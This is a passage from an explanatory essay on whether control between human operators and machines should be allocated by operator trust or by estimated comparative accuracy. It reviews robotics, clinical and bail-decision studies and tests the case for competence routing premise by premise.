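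The researchers call this approach competence-aware and define competence as the most efficient level of autonomy given how the human responds. They acknowledge that the system is therefore only as competent as the human believes it to be. If she overrides a robot that would have succeeded, it learns to leave that action to her. A system that learns from approvals can end up following the operator's trust. Learning from collisions or failed deliveries would not pass on her mistakes in the same way.

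### Switching on measured progress

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built a switcher that needs no model of either party. It is for robots used in places such as collapsed buildings, which an operator can drive with a joypad or send to a point on a map. A route planner calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal, and the switcher subtracts the actual speed. It smooths this error *e* over time:

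*E*ₜ = 0.06 · *e*ₜ + 0.94 · *E*ₜ₋₁.

The researchers' first version changed the controller whenever *E* passed 0.07 metres per second, a threshold they chose by matching operators' switches in an earlier experiment. The largest possible error is 0.1, so if a robot that had been on course suddenly stopped, *E* would pass the threshold after 20 readings. In a pilot test, this version switched far too often. The final version uses fuzzy logic, which replaces the sharp threshold with overlapping ranges for small, medium and large errors. It also doesn't switch while the robot is reversing, since the robot may be backing out of a tight spot.

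This switcher detects when whoever is in control, human or machine, is performing poorly by the planner's standard. It does not compare the two, and its designers assume that the other can do better. On terrain that neither can handle, it could switch control back and forth without improving performance.

The researchers ran one experiment with a simulated robot and one with a real robot in a university building. In both, operators also had a second task that distracted them from driving. The table shows the average time to finish the driving task. The two experiments used different routes, so the two columns aren't comparable.

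| Who could switch control | Simulated robot, 16 people | Real robot, 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (joypad only) | – | 366 seconds |
| Operator | 419 seconds | 328 seconds |
| Software | 392 seconds | – |
| Operator and software | 374 seconds | 350 seconds |

In the simulation, runs were significantly faster when the software could switch control, either alone or with the operator, than when only the operator could. People also rated these runs as less work. But the operator-only times came from the same people seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the gain. When both could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run. The software-only result is better evidence that the software helped, because operators couldn't use any skill they had gained at choosing when to switch. The software alone also switched only 3.1 times per run, compared with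 10.4 for operators alone.

With the real robot, operators were significantly faster when they switched between the joypad and autonomous driving themselves than when they used the joypad alone. Letting the software switch as well brought no significant improvement over either. Chiou and colleagues blame what they call a conflict for control. Operators sometimes left the planned route to read a hazard sign or squeeze past a box. The software registered this as poor progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the operators switched back. A pause of a couple of seconds after each switch didn't prevent this.

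The number of switches is consistent with that explanation. Operators made about 11.7 switches per run with the software active and 9.1 without it, and the software made another 3.4. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer, but it may have switched more often for operators who were already struggling.

Chiou and colleagues suggest that software that could infer the operator's intentions would avoid many of these conflicts. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) proposes such a scheme for remote handling, which estimates what the operator is trying to do and gradually shifts control between her and the robot according to its confidence in that estimate. This could reduce conflicts over the goal, but confidence about what she wants doesn't show whether she or the robot would do it better.

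### Scaling the operator's commands

A system can also judge the operator's skill and reduce the effect of her commands when they are poor. Broad, Schultz and colleagues (2016) did this in *Trust Adaptation Leads to Lower Control Effort in Shared Control*, using a simulated crane that carries a load on a string. The operator steers a target through a maze, and an automatic controller moves the crane so that the load follows about a second later. The "trust" in the title is the machine's trust in the operator, an estimate of her skill. Saeidi and Wang's teleoperation scheme also models the operator's trust in the robot.

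After each attempt, the software measures how far the load strayed from the operator's path and updates a score *τ* between 0.1 and 1. The score scales her speed, so at *τ* = 0.5 the target moves half as fast as she asks. It also sets a filter that removes quick movements above the frequency

*ω* = 2.9 · *τ*³ + 0.1 hertz.

At *τ* = 1 the filter removes almost nothing, only movements faster than 3 hertz. At *τ* = 0.5 it removes movements faster than 0.46 hertz, or about one back-and-forth movement every two seconds.

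Broad and colleagues recruited 22 people and analysed results from 20 of them. For one group the score stayed fixed after training, and for the other it kept changing. The two groups did equally well in the easy and medium mazes. In the hardest maze, the crane's controller needed significantly less effort in the group with the changing score.

That effort, the average size of the controller's commands, was the only measure of performance. Slower, smoother input tends to reduce it but, as the researchers acknowledge, can lengthen the task, so the result doesn't show that loads arrived sooner or hit fewer walls. Slowing people down can't fully explain the drop, though, because effort also fell among the seven people in the changing group whose scores rose. The system never estimates how well the machine would do alone, and the machine couldn't do this task alone because it needs a path to follow.

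### The closest comparison with trust-gated control

No published study appears to have tested a controller that compares expected results against one that sets control by operator trust alone. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) comes closest. In its simulation, a robot collects objects from shelves while a person watches. The robot can try to pick up an object or ask the person to do it by remote control, and the person can interrupt an attempt that looks likely to fail. The robot succeeds in 97% of easy attempts and 75% of hard ones. The pair scores 3 for a success, −4 for a failure, 1 when the robot asks for help and 0 when the person interrupts.

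Attempting a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points if nobody interrupts, which is more than the 1 point for asking for help. But data from 33 people suggested that people let the robot continue with a hard object 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. Interruptions therefore cut the value of an attempt to about 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust. The trust-aware policy asks for help with hard objects unless the estimated probability of high trust is above 0.73. The comparison policy used only the average rate of interruption, about 18%, which made an attempt worth 1.02 points, so it never asked for help.

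Eighteen new people worked with both policies, and the median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the other. Both policies used the robot's success rates, so the improvement came from adding predictions of interruptions to a plan already based on competence. Chen and colleagues also found an improvement with their table-clearing robot. The experiment didn't test what would happen if trust replaced the success rates.

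The comparison policy was also a weak baseline. It favored attempting a hard object over asking for help by only 0.02 points, so slightly different data would have made it ask every time. By the researchers' figures, that would have averaged about 76 points, roughly halfway between the two medians. Neither policy estimated the person's skill, because the team got 1 point for asking however well she did.

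Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, gave the supervisor a second task and modelled both her trust and her engagement. Their policy beat a baseline for most participants.

Trust can also grow under a controller that doesn't use it. In Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, ten people drove a simulated robot five times with the switcher based on measured progress. Their average trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5. Trust didn't correlate with how fast they finished, but with ten people and ratings this close to the maximum, the experiment could have detected only a very strong relationship. The researchers leave using trust in switching decisions to future work.

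## The argument for replacing trust with competence, premise by premise

Since nobody has tested comparative accuracy directly against operator trust, the case for replacing one with the other rests on an argument as well as on experiments. The argument has four premises:

1. The purpose of dividing work between a person and a machine is to get good outcomes.
2. A router can estimate comparative accuracy well enough on each case.
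3. Given that estimate, the operator's trust adds nothing.
4. People will let the router's assignment stand.

If all four are true, a system should send each case to whichever party is likelier to be right and ignore trust.

### Premise 1: the purpose is good outcomes

An operator might object, for reasons other than accuracy, that she never agreed to let software choose her cases or that she will have to answer for decisions she didn't make.

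In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) had 72 people fight simulated fires with two artificial agents. Each agent predicted how morally sensitive a decision was, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a badly injured victim, and left it to the person if the prediction passed a threshold. One agent gave people 71% of the decisions and the other 19%. People could take any decision back from either agent.

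The teams rescued about as many victims with either agent, and people trusted the competence of both about equally. But they had more moral trust in the agent that left them more decisions, seeing it as more ethical and sincere, and they overrode it less often. So people can care who decides even when the outcomes are similar. But only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the agents, and of those, 22 preferred the one that left them more decisions and 11 preferred the other.

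An organisation can deal with consent and responsibility directly by reserving some kinds of decision for a person and routing the rest by accuracy. Trust is a poor substitute for consent or responsibility. A controller that infers an operator's trust from her behaviour changes her share of control without asking for her consent, and a doctor who trusts the network completely may still have to answer for its grades.

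People's preferences about their work also seem to matter less as the stakes rise. *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, 2026) reports a study in which people wanted artificial teammates to consider their preferences only when the work wasn't critical. In urgent or high-stakes work, they cared most about efficiency. *Human Leading or Following Preferences* (2024) describes a similar compromise, in which a robot adapts to whether the person wants to lead but takes the lead back if she performs poorly, even if she would rather keep it.

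Giving people a say can also improve the outcome. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people assembling Tangram puzzles with a robot finished sooner and spent less time waiting when they could steer how the work was divided.

Centeio Jorge claims, in a proposition accompanying her thesis, that prioritising performance in human-machine teams isn't sustainable. If this is because people lose skill or motivation, it is a reason to measure outcomes over years instead of weeks, and the premise still holds.

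### Premise 2: a router can estimate comparative accuracy

Routers often fail to outperform the better of the human and the machine working alone. In the study of AI ratings, 260 ways of routing did slightly worse than that on average. Many organisations also lack the correct answers they would need to train a router.

The accuracy the estimate needs depends on which cases the router confuses. In the clinic example, giving the doctor a photograph of kind B instead of leaving it to the network raises the chance of a right answer by 8 points, while giving her one of kind C lowers it by 5. A router that mixes up B and C therefore improves accuracy if more than 5/13, or 38%, of the photographs it hands over are of kind B. Giving her a photograph of kind D lowers the chance by 30 points, so for a router that mixes up B and D, the share of kind B must be more than 30/38, or 79%. The clinic sees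 two photographs of kind B for every one of kind D, so handing over both kinds would lower its accuracy.

The clinic can check this on past cases before it gives the router any control. It has to repeat the check periodically because people's accuracy drifts, as Mou and colleagues showed. If the router fails, the clinic can give every photograph to whichever party is better on average. It would have reason to use the doctor's trust instead only if her trust tracked comparative accuracy better than the router did, and testing that would require the same correct answers used to check the router.

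So this premise is true of some tasks and false of others, but its failure is not by itself an argument for trust.

### Premise 3: trust adds nothing to the estimate

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) considers how a human could do better than a model that knew the true probability of every answer given its input. The human would need information missing from that input, like the friend who knows about the professor's broken leg.

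The same reasoning applies to her distrust. If she doubts the network because of something in the photograph, an accurate estimate of comparative accuracy already reflects whatever is sound in that doubt, but it can't reflect a doubt based on the patient's notes, which the router never sees.

Two hypothetical clinics use the same network on photographs that the router cannot distinguish. At both, the network is right 90% of the time and the doctor 85%, so the router assigns every photograph to the network. Each clinic's doctor distrusts the network on one photograph in ten.

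At one clinic, she distrusts the network when the notes mention earlier laser treatment, because it mistakes the scars for disease. On those photographs, the network is right 50% of the time and she is right 95%. Having her read them instead raises the clinic's accuracy from 90% to 94.5%.

At the other clinic, the doctor distrusts the network whenever the software has been slow to start that morning. The delay is unrelated to the photographs, so on those mornings the network is still right on 90% of them, while she is right on 85%. Giving her those photographs lowers overall accuracy from 90% to 89.5%.

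Both doctors give the same trust ratings and reject the network equally often, so a trust-gated controller would treat them alike. Telling the two cases apart requires the correct answers, but only for a few photographs. If each clinic scores the network on 12 photographs that its doctor distrusted, the chance that the network gets eight or fewer right is about 93% at the clinic with the laser scars and less than 3% at the clinic with the slow software.

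Something similar happens in real courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large US city who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. For each judge, it compared the share of released defendants who then missed court or were arrested again with the share that would have done so if the algorithm had chosen the same number of defendants to release.

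On average, the judges' overrides raised this misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. The two groups had similar years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used. The worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

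The economists had to estimate the missing outcomes of detained defendants, and relied on the near-random assignment of judges to cases. An override also isn't a measure of trust, although a system that infers trust from behaviour would record it.

Whether distrust helps also depends on the operator's skill. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, describe an experiment in which people supervised a team of unmanned vehicles. A computer model had predicted that lowering people's initial trust would improve results, because they would step in more often. Lowering trust did improve results among frequent video gamers, but it brought no improvement over all participants, and those with lowered trust made significantly more errors. The experimenter suspected that stepping in so often had overloaded them.

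The premise is therefore true of an operator's general level of trust and of habitual distrust, but not of her doubts about the machine on a particular case when they rest on facts the router lacks. The designer can let her flag such cases and give the flags to the router as another input. A router trained on outcomes would learn to act on the flags at the clinic with the laser scars and to ignore them at the other clinic.

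### Premise 4: people will let the assignment stand

An operator who distrusts the machine may take over its cases or stop making an effort on her own cases. In the clinic example, if the doctor regraded a random fifth of the photographs that the router assigns to the network, and her grades replaced the network's, accuracy would fall by 1.6 points, the clinic's entire gain from routing.

Software can often prevent this by not showing her the network's cases, as in the 2026 mammography trial. But then she can't flag the ones with laser scars either. Enforcing the assignment blocks well-founded distrust along with distrust that comes from habit. The clinic could instead let her claim a limited number of cases each week, and raise or lower the limit according to how often her claims are right.

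The road can't be hidden from a driver, so operators of cars and robots can usually step in, but how often they do depends on more than trust. In the study by Mangalindan and colleagues, people supervising a robot interrupted it at a rate of 17.3%. When Mangalindan and Srivastava gave supervisors a second task at the same time, the rate was 9.5%, possibly because their attention was divided.

Explaining an assignment can make people more likely to override it. When the firefighting agents described the possible consequences of each option, people took decisions back more often, particularly the more sensitive ones. Verhagen and colleagues interpret this as people taking on more moral responsibility.

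### Trust as evidence and trust as a forecast

Objections to the last two premises treat trust either as evidence of whether the human or the machine is more likely to be right, or as a predictor of whether the operator will go along with an assignment. A designer needs correct answers to check the evidence, but can make the prediction with only a log of interruptions, which starts to accumulate on the first day.

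Treating trust as evidence of competence and treating it as a forecast of the operator's behavior can also lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an operator distrusts a machine that is better than she is. A designer who treats her distrust as evidence would give her the case. One who treats it as a forecast would try to keep her from interrupting, for example by having the machine explain its decisions, and would give her the case only if an interruption would do more harm than letting her handle it.

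Mangalindan and Srivastava's robot uses its supervisor's trust to predict whether she will let it continue. While the robot collects objects, she also keeps a cursor on a moving ball. The scoring is the same as in the earlier study, so attempting a hard object scores better than asking for help only if she will let the robot continue at least 80% of the time (1 ÷ 1.25).

The researchers fitted a model to data from 11 people. For hard objects, the probability that a person lets the robot continue is

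P = 1 / (1 + e^{−(0.20·*T* + 0.40·*G* − 2.7)}),

where *T* is her trust in the robot and *G* is her engagement in the ball task, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Leaving aside the points for the ball task and any effect on later attempts, the robot should try a hard object only if her trust is at least 4.4 when her engagement is 8, or at least 8.4 when it is 6. At an engagement of 5, it would need a trust of 10.4, which is off the scale. The full policy, which also plans five steps ahead, likewise always asks for help with hard objects when engagement is below 5. It never asks for help with easy ones.

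A robot's requests for help also affect trust. In the fitted model, trust after each attempt is 92% of its previous value plus an amount that depends on the outcome. For hard objects, that amount is 0.78 after a success, 0.52 after a request for help and −0.43 after a failure. It is −0.12 after any interruption. With a hard object, a supervisor whose trust is 4 moves to about 4.5 if the robot succeeds, 4.2 if it asks for help, 3.6 if she interrupts and 3.3 if it fails.

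Five new people tried both this policy and a policy that always attempted the object. The robot estimated their trust from their interruptions and their performance on the ball task, rather than asking them about it as before. The trust-aware policy had a median score of 65.75 and 16 interruptions, compared with 57 and 23 for the other policy. Five people are too few to establish the size of the benefit. As in the earlier study, neither policy estimated the supervisor's skill, so the result is not evidence that trust indicates who is better at the task.

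An assignment can also change the operator's trust by revealing the machine's estimate of her. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, consider machines that allocate tasks by estimating whether a person can do a task and whether she is willing to. They point out that the allocation, its result and how the machine communicates it all affect how much she trusts the machine, and so how she works with it afterwards.

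Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, tested the communication part with 120 people in a simulated search and rescue. The machine rated how trustworthy each person was for different tasks. Every version that explained the rating raised people's trust and satisfaction, but showing it only as a graphic did not. At the clinic, this suggests telling the doctor why the router doesn't send her kind D, for example that her past grades on it were right 60% of the time. But the experiment used one simulated game, and a professional may react differently to hearing her own error rate.

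In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) propose a system with two AI advisers. The human makes every decision, so the system routes advice instead of control. One adviser learns to agree with people on cases where people are confident, and the other learns to be right on cases where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever adviser is more confident.

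The design depends on a model in which a person keeps her own answer when she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with a probability equal to the share of confident cases on which it agrees with her. Suppose she is confident on half the cases and right on 90% of them, and right on 50% of the rest. An adviser that is right on 80% of her unsure cases but agrees with her on only 60% of the confident ones gives the team 79% accuracy. Adding a second adviser that agrees with her on 95% of the confident cases raises this to about 84%. The extra agreement helps only by making her more likely to take advice when she is unsure. A router that gave the unsure cases to the first adviser would reach 85%.

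The researchers tested the design on pictures of dogs and everyday objects, with simulated people based on real people's accuracy and confidence. They report relative gains in team accuracy of up to 9% over an ordinary AI and 6% over a single AI trained for team performance. Accuracy rose to 75.1% from 69.1% and 70.9%, gains of 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points.

The pair of advisers was right on 82.6% of the pictures by itself, so the simulated people scored 7.5 points lower than they would have by always following it. The design therefore recovers part of what a team loses when premise 4 fails. It would do more harm with people who sometimes change a confident answer, because an adviser trained to agree with them would stop correcting their confident mistakes. If they found out that it was trained to agree, they would also have good reason to trust it less.

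### Which premises each setting satisfies

Repeated screening with later outcomes comes closest to satisfying all four premises. A breast screening programme can agree on how much a missed cancer matters compared with a false alarm, and it collects thousands of outcomes to estimate accuracy from, although some take years. It can check radiologists' doubts against those outcomes, and its software can send each mammogram to either a radiologist or the machine alone.

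In one-off emergencies, such as a building fire or a rare aircraft failure, no series of similar cases exists from which to estimate anyone's accuracy. Drills and simulations can supply some, but only for emergencies that someone foresaw. The person on the scene is also more likely to know something that no sensor has recorded, and she will probably act on it whatever the router decides. The outcome matters most here, as Centeio Jorge's participants thought, but Verhagen and colleagues' participants also wanted to make the most sensitive decisions themselves. These preferences could be consistent if people want the work done by whichever is better, human or machine, but want a human to choose which lives to put at risk. The sensible arrangement is to choose a default assignment in advance and let the person on the scene override it.

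A new machine with no record fails premise 2, sometimes only briefly. If the organisation has old cases that include both the human's answer and the correct one, it can run the machine on them and make the comparison within days. If not, it can record the machine's answers without showing them to the people deciding, who make every decision until enough correct answers have arrived. An operator's trust in the first week can reflect little beyond the machine's reputation and her attitude to machines in general, so it is weak evidence about competence. It is still useful for predicting whether operators will use the machine, because a machine they switch off on the first day never builds a record.

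### What each scheme needs and how it fails

The table compares the two approaches in their pure forms. Hussein and colleagues distinguish trust models with preset parameters from those that update on data from the operator as she works. Trust-gated control can use either.

| | Trust-gated control | Competence routing |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The operator's ratings or behaviour, or a model of her trust with preset parameters | Both parties' answers and the correct answers for past cases |
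| What it does with no data | Starts from preset parameters or a first rating | Can't compare the parties, so gives every case to one of them or follows a fixed rule |
| How it fails | Gives control to a machine the operator overtrusts, or leaves a good machine unused | Sends cases to the weaker party when its records are biased or out of date |
| Who notices | The operator, if the machine's errors are visible to her | Whoever scores the answers, once the correct ones arrive |

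Overtrust can go unnoticed until an accident happens. Hussein and colleagues give the example of a Tesla whose Autopilot failed to recognise a concrete barrier in March 2018. Tesla later said the driver had time to prevent the fatal crash but took no action. A competence router's mistakes can be just as hard for an operator to see, because she handles only her own cases and can't tell how the machine is doing on the rest.

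If a doctor's distrust keeps a good network switched off, the clinic won't learn which of its errors the network could have prevented unless someone runs the network in the background and scores its answers.
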